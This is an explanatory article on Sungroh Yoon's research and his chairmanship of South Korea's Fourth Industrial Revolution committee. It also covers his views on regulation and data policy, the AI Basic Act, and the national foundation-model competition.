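# Sungroh Yoon on AI policy and trustworthy AI in South Korea

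## Yoon's career and the committee he chaired

Sungroh Yoon (윤성로) is a South Korean machine learning researcher and a professor at Seoul National University. From 2020 to 2022 he chaired the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a body of private experts and ministers that deliberated on digital policy. Korean governments used the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for economic change driven by AI, data and connected devices. Yoon has spoken publicly about how far the state should regulate new technology, how companies should get access to data and what kinds of AI South Korea should build. His laboratory studies some of the faults in AI systems that governments want fixed. The press also spells his name Yoon Sung-ro, Yoon Seong-ro or Yoon Sung-roh. He should not be confused with Yoon Suk-yeol, the president whose government abolished the committee in 2022.

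### Training and university career

Yoon was born in Seoul in 1973 and earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Seoul National University, then a master's and a doctorate at Stanford. According to NordTalks' *Sungroh Yoon*, a speaker biography from his time as chair, his graduate work was in unsupervised machine learning, in which a program looks for structure in unlabelled data. A faculty listing at Seoul National University shows that he was a research assistant at Stanford from 2000 to 2005 and a postdoctoral fellow there in 2006, then worked at the chip maker Intel's headquarters in Santa Clara until 2007. Seoul National University's *People*, his laboratory's staff page, records that the postdoctoral post was in both electrical engineering and genetics, and he returned to genetics in his later research.

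Yoon described these years in a talk at a 2025 symposium that his university held with the American AI company OpenAI; the transcript is in OpenAI's *Future of AI*. He said he had lived in Silicon Valley for nearly ten years and thought of it as a second home. He received his doctorate on the day Steve Jobs told Stanford's graduates to stay hungry and stay foolish. Yoon joked that he "should have dropped out" and that Jobs must have meant people like him, who had turned down startups to finish a degree.

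Yoon returned to Korea in 2007 as an assistant professor at Korea University. In 2012 he moved to Seoul National University, which gave him its education award in 2013. He spent 2016 and 2017 as a visiting professor of neuroscience at Stanford and was vice chair of his department until 2019. He was an associate dean of engineering from 2019 to 2021, and for part of that time he also chaired a presidential committee.

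His group, the Data Science and AI Laboratory, has more than forty graduate students. They work on large language models, software agents, robots and medical AI, and several also list "responsible AI" as a research area. Many former members now work at Samsung, LG, SK and Hyundai, and others teach at Korean universities.

### Three results from the laboratory

The gene-editing work came first. CRISPR, the standard editing technique, uses an enzyme to cut DNA and a short molecule called a guide RNA to steer the enzyme to its target. Some guides work far better than others, and biologists used to find the good ones by making many and testing each. Kim, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning improves prediction of CRISPR-Cpf1 guide RNA activity*, trained a neural network to predict how well a guide would work. Yoon is one of the paper's nine authors. The training data recorded how often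 editing left small insertions or deletions at each of 15,000 target sequences. Cells pack some stretches of DNA tightly, so a second version of the model also took in how accessible the DNA was at the target, and it predicted better than the first. Lee (2018), in *Researchers develop AI that improves accuracy for genome editing*, reported that a Yonsei University team under Kim Hyung-bum made the measurements and that Yoon applied the deep learning. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with experimental results, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for earlier programs. Yoon told Lee that researchers would now need to make and test only a few candidates. In the 2025 talk he called this a method for designing "genetic scissors", which slightly overstates it, because the model predicts how well a guide will work and the biologist still has to choose one.

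Yoon was corresponding author of *Glow-TTS* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2020), a speech synthesis paper written with two researchers at the Korean company Kakao Enterprise. Leading systems of the time, such as Tacotron 2, produced speech one slice after another, so long sentences took longer, and repeated words could cause errors. Faster systems produced all the slices together, but they first needed a slow system to match each slice to its bit of text. Glow-TTS finds the matches without a slow system, using the fact that a person reading aloud goes through the text in order and skips nothing. Each slice must therefore belong either to the same speech unit as the slice before it or to the next unit, so the search compares only two options at each point. Glow-TTS ran 15.7 times faster than Tacotron 2 on average, and listeners rated the two about equally (4.01 and 3.88, against 4.54 for recordings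 of a real voice). The speed-up applies to only one stage of the process, though, which produces a kind of sound chart. A second program turns the chart into audio, and it took 96% of the time in a full test.

The third result concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. In training, the computer adds noise to real pictures at many strengths, and a network learns to predict what was added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its prediction until an image appears. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, with Yoon again as corresponding author, examined which noise strengths the network learns most from. When the noise is faint, the network can repair a pixel by using its neighbours, so it learns little about what the picture shows. When the noise hides the content, the network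 has to learn what a face or a bird looks like. The researchers argued that standard training still gave too much weight to faint noise. They therefore divided the usual training weight at each noise level by (k + SNR)^γ, where SNR is the ratio of picture to noise, k was set to 1, and γ, either 0.5 or 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. Faint noise means a high SNR, so those levels count for less. On a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better, the score fell from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds.

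### The appointment and the committee he took over

The Blue House, then the president's office, announced on 13 February 2020 that President Moon Jae-in had appointed Yoon as the committee's chair. In *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair*, Ryu quoted the spokesperson, Kang Min-seok, who called Yoon a leading authority on AI and big data and pointed to his experience working with industry. Kang also said the government expected Yoon to push through regulatory reform. Yoon's first term was for one year from 14 February 2020, and he remained chair into 2022.

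The committee was then a little over two years old. Public interest in the Fourth Industrial Revolution had surged after March 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and candidates in the 2017 presidential election took up the phrase. According to *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024), a policy study by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, Moon's government issued a presidential decree in August 2017 and set up the committee that October, directly under the president. Its job was to discuss strategy and coordinate the ministries' work. At least twenty private experts sat on it, along with the heads of four ministries: science and ICT, industry, small business, and labour.

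Yoon's first full set of members took office in March 2020. Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* that the committee had 26 members, 20 of them private and 6 from government. The private members had an average age of 45 and came from universities and from companies such as SK Telecom and Kakao Mobility. By then the committee also served as the national AI committee, and was to review and coordinate the ministries' plans for carrying out the national AI strategy the government had published in 2019. Yoon said at the start that AI would be the committee's main business that year.

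The committee's powers are less clear than its membership. It could deliberate on national plans and approve them, and in spring 2021 one of its officials described it as a "deliberative and decision-making body". In its first years it produced strategies for AI research and development and for smart cities, and in February 2021 it approved a national data plan. But its approval did not guarantee that a plan would be carried out. The committee does not appear in the Japan Science and Technology Agency's description of the research budget procedure, in which the science and finance ministries draw up the figures, a separate presidential council on science deliberates, and the National Assembly makes the final decision. Ministries ran their own programmes, and only the Assembly could change a statute. On such matters the committee could make recommendations, as it formally did to the government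 in 2019, and then try to persuade the ministries.

### "Nominal and ineffective"

At his first press conference, on 19 February 2020, Yoon had to answer critics' charge that the committee was "nominal and ineffective". Bu does not name the critics in *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation... Tada Needs Coexistence with Existing Industries"*. Yoon had been in the post for five days, so the complaint was about the committee he had inherited. He replied that it would improve through close cooperation with the government, naming the Blue House's digital innovation secretary and the Ministry of Science and ICT as partners. He also announced a team that would visit companies and look for rules that needed changing. In Bu's account, he did not ask for new legal powers, so his plan depended on working with the people who already had them.

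The Japanese agency's study partly supports the critics. It argues that the Fourth Industrial Revolution was so broad a subject that the committee was bound to overlap with other bodies, among them the council of economic ministers, a special committee on bioscience and the Carbon Neutrality Commission. It describes Korean science policy as having many decision-making bodies and no real command centre. A science ministry office was supposed to coordinate policy, but its head was only a vice minister and could not easily direct full ministers. The study also says that the committee produced results of its own, and counts its mix of officials and private experts as a success. On this evidence, "nominal" fairly described the committee's power over the ministries, but "ineffective" goes too far.

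A year later, in January 2021, the government amended the founding decree to give the committee responsibility for national data policy and brought in the Prime Minister, Jung Sye-kyun, alongside Yoon. Cha, in *Jung Sye-kyun*, described the change as a move from a single private chair to a "control tower" that included the Prime Minister and had more power to settle differences between ministries. Jung chaired the plenary meeting on 17 February. Yoon told the meeting that among the tasks in the new data plan "there is hardly any that a single ministry can solve alone", and he hoped that the proposals from the private sector would not end as a one-time effort. His remarks came close to conceding the critics' point that the committee could propose tasks but relied on others to carry them out.

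The new membership followed in May 2021. Koo's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term* lists 34 members, with the Prime Minister and Yoon as co-chairs, 19 other private members and 13 from government. The number of government members had more than doubled in fourteen months, while the number of private members had hardly changed. Including more ministries, under a Prime Minister who outranked them, made agreements more likely to hold after the meetings ended. But the committee lost some of its character as a private voice addressing the state, although private members kept a majority.

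Yoon Suk-yeol became president in May 2022 and began cutting the number of decision-making bodies. The committee, one of eleven connected with the science ministry to be cut, closed on 15 August 2022. A new Digital Platform Government committee took over its work, though the Japanese agency notes that the two had different aims.

### After 2022

No record has been found of Yoon holding a government advisory post after 2022, though he may have held one. His laboratory's page lists the chairmanship as his most recent public office. His biography for the 2025 symposium mentions no later government role, but it also lists him as a member of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, a learned society.

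Yoon was not among the leaders named for the presidential AI committee that started work in September 2024. In the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), the government named Yeom Jae-ho, a university president, as vice chair, along with the chairs of five subcommittees. One of the five chairs, Oh Hye-yeon of the technical university KAIST, had sat on Yoon's committee in its third and fourth terms, and another had led the Digital Platform Government committee. The announcement does not list all thirty private members, so Yoon may still have been an ordinary member.

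A presidential decree of September 2025 renamed that body the National AI Strategy Committee, enlarged it from 45 members to 50 and gave it the task of coordinating AI policy between ministries, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). President Lee Jae-myung chairs it, with a full-time vice chair, according to Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Yoon-Young Kim Appointed Member of National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberation Body* (2025). No president ever chaired Yoon's committee. Nothing so far connects Yoon with the new committee, and he spoke about national AI policy at the 2025 symposium as a professor.

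## Regulation and data: let firms try first

Yoon set out his view of regulation at his first press conference, on 19 February 2020. He compared innovation to a locomotive. According to Bu's report, he argued that the locomotive becomes difficult to build if the state makes rules before it exists because people might climb aboard. He also said that regulation should not hold up innovation: "When performing CPR, one does not worry about broken ribs." He added that he had long said in private that "differences in regulation create differences in technological capability".

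### The locomotive and the broken ribs

The locomotive comparison assumes that a technology does little harm while engineers are still building it, so the state loses nothing by waiting to regulate it until it is ready to use. This is true of an engine in a workshop, but less so of software and online services, which companies often improve by watching how customers use them. Those customers are exposed to any harm while the product is still being developed. Waiting also makes regulation harder, because a finished product has customers and investors who will resist new rules.

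The CPR comparison is about which harms are worth accepting. A rescuer risks breaking ribs because the patient will otherwise die, because ribs heal, and because the person who is hurt is also the person who is saved. The argument is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. A company can usually survive a year's wait for a permit. Some harms are permanent, such as a death in a driverless car test or the leak of a medical record. And the people harmed by a new service are often not the people who gain from it. A check beforehand can be worth the delay when a harm would be permanent, because a penalty afterwards cannot undo it. Yoon made no exception for such harms in the remarks Bu reported, though a press conference leaves little room for exceptions.

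His claim about capability is harder to test. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (2025) reported on a parliamentary hearing at which the science ministry cited a 2024 survey of national AI technology. The survey put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States, Japan 1.5, Europe 1.0 and China 0.9. Europe ranked ahead of South Korea despite having some of the world's strictest privacy law, so regulation can hardly be the whole explanation. But countries also differ in money, chips and researchers, and the ranking cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of regulation.

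South Korea already had a cautious way of letting firms try first, a regulatory sandbox that suspends particular rules for a company during a trial limited in time, place and scale. The government's white paper *신기술이 빛을 보게 하다* (2022) credited the scheme with 4.8 trillion won of investment and more than 6,000 new jobs in three years. These are the government's own figures, and they do not show how much of the investment would have come without the scheme. Kwon Eun-gu (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, describes the exemption as a conditional permit for an experiment. The company must still pay for any damage it causes, and officials can stop the trial if it endangers people.

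Kwon, a patent attorney, also asks who carries the risk. In May 2026 the science ministry approved a trial of an AI system for treating severe injuries. The system records video in the trauma room without prior consent, because many patients are unconscious, and the trial's conditions require consent afterwards and steps to hide people's identities. The patients at least stand to benefit from better care. On the same day the ministry let operators of delivery robots use unedited video to make the robots safer, though the pedestrians in that video had not signed up for a trial.

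### Tada

Yoon also had to comment on Tada, a service that let people in Seoul call an eleven-seat van and a driver through an app. The start-up VCNC and its parent company, the car-sharing firm Socar, launched it in 2018. Legally, the passenger was renting the van. South Korean law generally barred rental companies from supplying drivers, but Tada relied on an exception for vans with 11 to 15 seats. Taxi drivers saw Tada as a taxi service operating without the licences that many of them had paid a great deal for. Prosecutors charged the heads of both companies in 2019.

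On the day of Yoon's press conference, the Seoul Central District Court acquitted Socar's Lee Jae-woong and VCNC's Park Jae-wook of breaking the Passenger Transport Service Act. The court accepted that a Tada ride was a very short rental with a driver, which the law then allowed.

Yoon said that he respected the ruling and was wary of commenting on an ongoing dispute. He called Tada an innovative technology, but also "an industry that must coexist with existing industries", and said the government had to help resolve the conflict. Bu's report doesn't explain his reasoning further. This position is more moderate than his CPR comparison and fits badly with it. If Tada was the patient, the taxi drivers' lost income was the broken ribs, and Yoon was now asking the government to worry about them.

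Despite the acquittal, Tada stopped its van service in April 2020. The National Assembly had narrowed the exception in March to tourist trips, and only for rentals that lasted at least six hours or began or ended at an airport or port. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, but by then the Tada name belonged to a service that used licensed taxis. Critics called the amendment the "Tada ban law", while the transport ministry called it the "Mobility Innovation Act" in *MOLIT launches Mobility Innovation Committee* (2020), which announced a new body to work out detailed rules for app-based transport.

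Tada only partly supports Yoon's argument. The legislature shut down a popular service within weeks of a court finding it lawful, and other founders could reasonably conclude that obeying the existing law would not protect them. But the legislature acted only after Tada's vans had been on the road for well over a year, and the objections came from people who said they were already losing money.

### The decree under the Data 3 Acts

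On data, Yoon focused more on what the rules should allow than on whether to regulate. In early 2020, the National Assembly amended the Data 3 Acts, which cover personal information, credit information and information networks, to allow wider use of data. The amendments introduced "pseudonymous information", meaning records that can identify a person only when combined with further information. Companies could use such records without consent for purposes such as statistics and research.

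The dispute that spring was over the decree that would put the personal information law into practice. On 28 May 2020 Yoon met telecoms companies, the internet firms Naver and Kakao, and industry associations, who complained that the draft took back much of what the law had given. Cho (2020), in *Controversy Over Obstructive Enforcement Decree*, lists four conditions that a company would have to meet before using personal information for a further purpose without consent:

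- the new use had to be significantly relevant to the original purpose;
- the person could have predicted it;
- it did not harm the interests of a third party;
- the company had pseudonymised the data.

Under the draft, a shop could have used its customers' delivery addresses to decide where to build a warehouse only if the plan passed all four tests. Cho describes this as much stricter than the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives companies a similar list of factors to weigh against one another. Companies also objected to vague terms such as "significant relevance" because they could not predict how an official would interpret them.

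Yoon promised to take these complaints to the government and offered to hold one of the committee's "hackathons", meetings where the parties to a dispute try to negotiate a settlement. He said the aim was "safe data utilization" in line with the law's original intent. In Cho's account, he did not say which conditions should be dropped. The final decree, which took effect that August, asked companies to consider the four points instead of requiring them to satisfy all four.

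Yoon called for a national chief data officer in November 2020, after hearing about other countries' strategies from the ambassadors of Colombia, France and the Netherlands (Jo, 2020, *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations*). A chief data officer usually decides how an organisation collects, shares and protects its data, but Jo does not say what powers Yoon wanted the national post to have. In September 2021 Yoon said that his own committee was temporary and that the country needed a longer-lasting organisation to deal with disputes over data and AI.

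### MyData and the fear of leaks

Yoon made his fullest case on data for MyData, a scheme under which people can have their personal data sent to a service they choose. The committee approved a national plan for it in June 2021. As Cha reported in *MyData Full-Scale Promotion* (2021), the plan rests on a right to data portability: a bank or hospital must in principle hand over a person's data when that person asks. It was to begin with finance and the public sector and then spread to health care and telecoms. In finance, a transfer works roughly like this:

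1. A customer opens the app of an approved MyData company and chooses a bank and the records it should send, such as balances and loans.
2. The customer proves their identity electronically and consents to the transfer.
3. The app sends the request to the bank, which checks the identity and the consent.
4. The bank sends a copy of the records through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel between computer programs.
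5. The app combines them with records from other institutions and can, for example, show all the customer's debts on one screen.
6. The customer can later check how companies are using the data, and can withdraw consent to stop further transfers.

Interviewed that September in Cha's *MyData, a solution to challenges in the 4th Industrial Revolution era* (2021), Yoon called MyData "a clever solution" to the conflict between using data and protecting it, because the individual decides. About 100 companies were expected to enter the financial market by the end of that year.

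Civic groups feared leaks. A transfer does add to that risk, because the bank keeps its records and the app now holds a copy, so the data can leak from either. The app's copy may also reveal more, since it combines accounts from separate institutions. Yoon said he understood the concern, but that penalties and protective measures could deal with it and it was wrong not to use data "just because it is scary". He also pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Act would take precedence over the new data law. Protective measures do reduce the chance of a leak, but penalties come after one, when the customer can't make the data private again. Consent also has limits, because a customer can agree to a transfer without being able to judge how well the company guards its servers.

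Yoon was more neutral on other disputes. The financial regulator's guidelines stopped teenagers aged 14 and over from sending their data to profit-making MyData companies. He explained the regulator's caution and the companies' wish to win future customers without taking a side. He wanted a task force of the interested parties to decide how far institutions should open their APIs.

The National Assembly had just passed the Data Framework Act, which Cha's article calls the Data Basic Act. Yoon said it would open up business in processing, valuing and trading data. In his view, the Data 3 Acts had started the discussion, and the new law laid the foundation for building an industry. He said experts still needed to work out how to value data, encourage trading, control quality and settle disputes.

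MyData complicates the argument he made in 2020. Banks had little reason to give valuable customer records to competitors, and the scheme depended on a law that required it. In this case regulation came before the new services and made them possible.

The state has since opened up personal data further. In August 2026, Kwon writes, the National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act so that developers can train AI on lawfully collected personal data when pseudonymous or anonymous data is not enough. They must show a public need, take stronger precautions and get approval from the privacy regulator. Some companies could previously do this, but only inside the sandbox. The change takes effect six months after promulgation.

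### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. A search in Korean found no statement by Yoon about it, though he may have made one. His remarks of 2020 came nearly five years before the Act passed, so they do not show what he thinks of it.

The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build other firms' AI into their own products. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that adds a bought-in language model to its customer service chatbot. A company whose staff merely use AI to summarise internal documents does not fall under the Act for that reason alone. The main duties depend on the kind of AI:

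| Kind of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in listed areas such as health care, hiring, lending and criminal investigation | Check before launch whether the system counts as high-impact; tell users about the AI; manage risks, explain results and protect users |
| Generative | Systems that produce text, sound, images or other output by imitating the data they learned from | Tell users in advance; label the output, and more clearly where people could mistake it for something real |
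| High-performance | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor for safety incidents |

A company that cannot tell whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) explains in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that operators of high-impact AI must also publish their plans for managing risk and protecting users. However, they only have to make an effort to assess the effects on basic rights.

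The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros. The South Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Too heavy or too weak

Companies objected to the Act long before it took effect. At the hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked for the parts that promote AI to start first and for a grace period of two to three years on the rest. Officials can inspect a company because of a complaint, and he worried that a competitor could file a false one. In a survey that December, which Helen Lee cites, 98% of 101 local AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

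*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, makes the most detailed case against the rules. ITIF supports the Act's national strategy and most of its help for industry. But it argues that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover statistical models in spreadsheets, and that computing power is a poor measure of danger. For high-impact AI, ITIF would replace much of the paperwork with performance tests, using standards set by the ministry that knows each sector. The point about paperwork is strong, since a company can complete every form and still release a system that makes bad decisions.

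Other critics start from the same vague definitions but conclude that the public has too little protection. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, Yang Seung-yub (2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, argues that the Act is much more specific about promoting industry than about protecting rights. Yang notes that, unlike the European law, it bans no uses of AI outright. Telling users about an AI may not help them, because those who object may have no choice but to give up the service. Yang also notes that the Act does not name social security among its high-impact areas, even though an AI that decides who receives benefits could threaten a person's livelihood.

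According to Helen Lee, civil-society groups also complain of weak accountability. Her example is Grok, a model from the American company xAI that could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image and could fine the company if the label were missing, but it would do nothing for the person in the picture. Another South Korean law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them, so victims do have some protection.

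The two complaints are compatible. A start-up without lawyers may spend heavily on finding out whether the Act covers it, while a large company could easily afford the maximum fine. Clearer definitions would help the start-up but would not make the fine more of a deterrent to the large company.

### The Act in late 2026

Lawmakers have kept proposing changes to the Act, some to tighten it and some to loosen it. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, and a third would drop the labelling duty where AI has only corrected colours or filled in a background.

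In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, sent the science ministry 19 requests (Park Dong-hae, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*). The federation wants the law to treat AI for internal work differently from services for customers, unless the AI is high-impact. It also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, since the current wording might cover a program that only produces a score or a probability. And it says that a company that turns another company's general-purpose AI to a high-impact use should be the one to manage the risk.

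On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that now coordinates AI policy, decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. The decision leaned towards industry, but it allowed quick legislation where misuse of AI endangers people and existing law is inadequate. Members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

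Ten days later the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a gap that clarification would have to close. Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports her example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue that the Act does not apply because it provides customers with loans, not AI, and that it therefore need not tell applicants that an AI assessed them. An applicant who does not know about the AI can hardly challenge its decision. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, without saying that the reading was correct. The federation's proposal need not conflict with hers, because it would keep high-impact AI under the Act even when a company uses it internally.

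At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said that the Act also deals too little with compensation and with how developers and operators should share the blame for an accident. He still wanted the government to study the costs and benefits of any new rule before legislating. Companies are preparing for duties whose details remain unsettled. The science ministry published draft notices on high-impact and high-performance AI in March and July, but had not issued the final versions by late October. The promised year without fines ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it.

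## National strategy: Korean models, AI in factories and talent

Yoon gave his fullest known account of national AI strategy on 11 September 2025, at a joint symposium of Seoul National University and OpenAI. The two institutions signed a cooperation agreement that morning, and Asia Economy's *Seoul National University Hosts a Discussion with OpenAI's Chris Rehbein* gives the same date. A brief search found no Korean interviews with Yoon or columns by him from 2023 to 2026, though some may well exist.

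He argued that South Korea should build on what it already does well, listing memory chips, manufacturing, robotics, shipbuilding, health care and popular culture. He described the country as "not just a consumer of AI, but an enabler and innovator". He already held this view in November 2020, when Jo reported that Yoon wanted to "integrate AI into Korea's competitive sectors".

### Sovereign AI

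Yoon called the push for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country builds and controls itself, "both exciting and controversial". He saw its advantages as strategic independence, a better fit with Korean culture, and control over the country's data. He also mentioned a suggestion that South Korea could export AI for military intelligence along with its tanks and missiles, as a Korean counterpart to the American software company Palantir.

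He also raised three objections to this. Korean developers might only repeat others' work instead of using existing models. Building a national model might resemble the many attempts to replace Microsoft Windows, most of which failed. South Korea also has less to spend than the United States or China. Yoon said it was "still not clear which side will be correct".

The Windows comparison is only partly right. Competing operating systems struggled largely because people depended on programs that ran only on Windows. A company can switch language models far more easily, since they take instructions in ordinary language. A newcomer can therefore win or lose customers quickly.

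The three advantages are clearest over foreign models that run on their makers' servers. They are weaker over open-weight models, which anyone can download. A Korean hospital could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers without sending records abroad, and train it further on Korean text. But it would have no guarantee that the Chinese company would release the next version. Many Korean workplaces already use such models, as the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged in Seo Hyo-bin's *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (2026).

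### The scaling law

Yoon based the objection about resources on the scaling law, which he summarised by saying that performance is "often proportional to the resources you put in". The actual relationship is less generous. In a version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls with the computing power that goes into training it, C, roughly as

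L ∝ C^(−0.05)

as long as the model and its training data grow as well. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A second cut of 11% takes ten times as much computing power again. Developers keep paying because a small fall in this error can bring a large improvement on difficult tasks.

Yoon described Korea's resources as "at least a bit smaller" than those of the two leaders, which understates the gap. In Asia Economy's *Establishing 'AI Sovereignty' Should Take Priority Over Developing Korean-Style AI*, the economic commentator Kim Sang-cheol put the American Stargate data-centre project at about 730 trillion won and South Korea's planned national computing centre at 2 trillion won. Kim concluded that South Korea should build specialised AI in a few fields, and called this "sovereign AI". Yoon had warned that people use the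 term in different ways.

Data and training methods matter as well as computing power, because improving them lets a developer get more from the same chips. The government's competition soon produced an example.

### Five teams, then three

The government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. It chose five teams to build large models that others could adapt to many tasks, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The teams would compete for state support, mainly access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI, and the government would drop the weaker teams in stages.

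In January 2026 Naver Cloud and NC AI failed the first evaluation, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage passed. Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the dispute was about the models' originality. Originality matters because a model that relies on foreign components leaves its owner partly dependent on their makers. The ministry decided to recruit another team, and the start-up Motif Technologies competed in the next round.

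Motif's model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, had outscored two of the country's largest business groups. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the test, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

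The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif on 18 August. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25, according to Ahn Se-jun's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026). Only 4 points separated first from last on the benchmarks, compared with 5 on users' ratings. Motif came first on the benchmarks with 24.6 but last on users' ratings with 14.1, and its total of 65.8 was the lowest of the four. Critics pointed out in Lee Na-yeon's *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나* (2026) that users knew which company had made each model, so a famous name could have helped. The ministry had thought it pointless to hide the names because users can often identify a model from its answers. In November the body that runs the tests advertised for computers to conduct a blind evaluation, but the ministry had not confirmed that the final round would be blind.

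Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argues in Seo Hyo-bin's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (2026) that a sovereign model has to suit Korean factories, language, culture and security needs, which global tests hardly measure. In the same article, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that if a foreign ranking counts for too much, the national budget will go towards climbing it. Both points are reasons not to rely on benchmarks alone, and they support Yoon's argument about cultural fit. But users' ratings measure that fit poorly if they partly reflect the brand.

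The project has also raised South Korea's standing in Stanford University's AI Index, which credited the country with eight notable models from 2025, third after the United States and China. Asia Economy's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reported that Stanford raised the number from five after the science ministry asked it to check again. The count shows how many models drew attention, but it is only weak evidence of how close they are to the best.

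### A larger programme for 2027

By autumn 2026 the government doubted that the project could reach its original target. It kept the competition going but planned a separate programme for a "frontier" model, meaning one near the top of the world rankings. The two compare as follows:

| | Foundation model project | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | Planned for March 2027 |
| Goal | Originally 95% of the performance of leading models | Close to China's best open models |
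| Chips | About 1,000 GPUs per team | More than 10,000 GPUs |
| Money | About 40 billion won per team for six months of GPU use | About 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors |
| Selection | Two finalists from three teams, in February 2027 | Open call, with a choice around February 2027 |

Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, gave the reasons in Ahn Se-jun's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026). He said that 1,000 GPUs per team could not close the gap, and that matching the richest American companies was an unrealistic goal. Both statements support the objection about resources that Yoon had described a year earlier. By the 2020 formula, ten times as many chips running for the same time would cut a model's error by only about 11%, so the programme will need better methods as well as more hardware.

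Even if a Korean model meets the new goal of coming close to China's best open models, it will compete with those models, which companies can download for free. Buyers will choose it only if they value its Korean origin or find that it does Korean work better.

Bae defends having two programmes by saying that many industries need a cheap, fast and secure model more than a huge one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the division will last. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026), he says that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model once it existed. His objection is weak on cost, since a factory that needs a model to sort fault reports has little reason to pay for the most capable one. In the same article, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asks the government to say what the frontier model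 is for, because next year's frontier will differ from today's.

Some also worry about favouritism. Bae told a parliamentary hearing that the ministry had first meant to give the frontier work to the project's two finalists. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* that the ministry switched to an open call, and from grants to investment, to avoid being accused of lavishing money on particular firms. An opposition lawmaker still feared that a company with 16 trillion won in capital would become a privileged monopoly.

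The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It contains 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for the chips, data and people needed to start on a top-tier Korean model, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (2026).

### AI in factories

Yoon responded to the American and Chinese lead by looking for a field where South Korea could be different, and he pointed to physical AI, which acts in the material world. He defined it broadly to include robots, "world models" that predict how surroundings will change, and models that turn camera images and a spoken instruction into movement. His main example was manufacturing.

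He noted that South Korea ranks first in the world for robot density, the number of robots per worker. The ranking shows that Korean factories buy robots and know how to use them, but not that Korean companies make the best robots or the software that controls them. A stronger argument for the strategy is that foreign developers cannot easily collect data from inside Korean shipyards and chip plants, though they can collect text from the internet.

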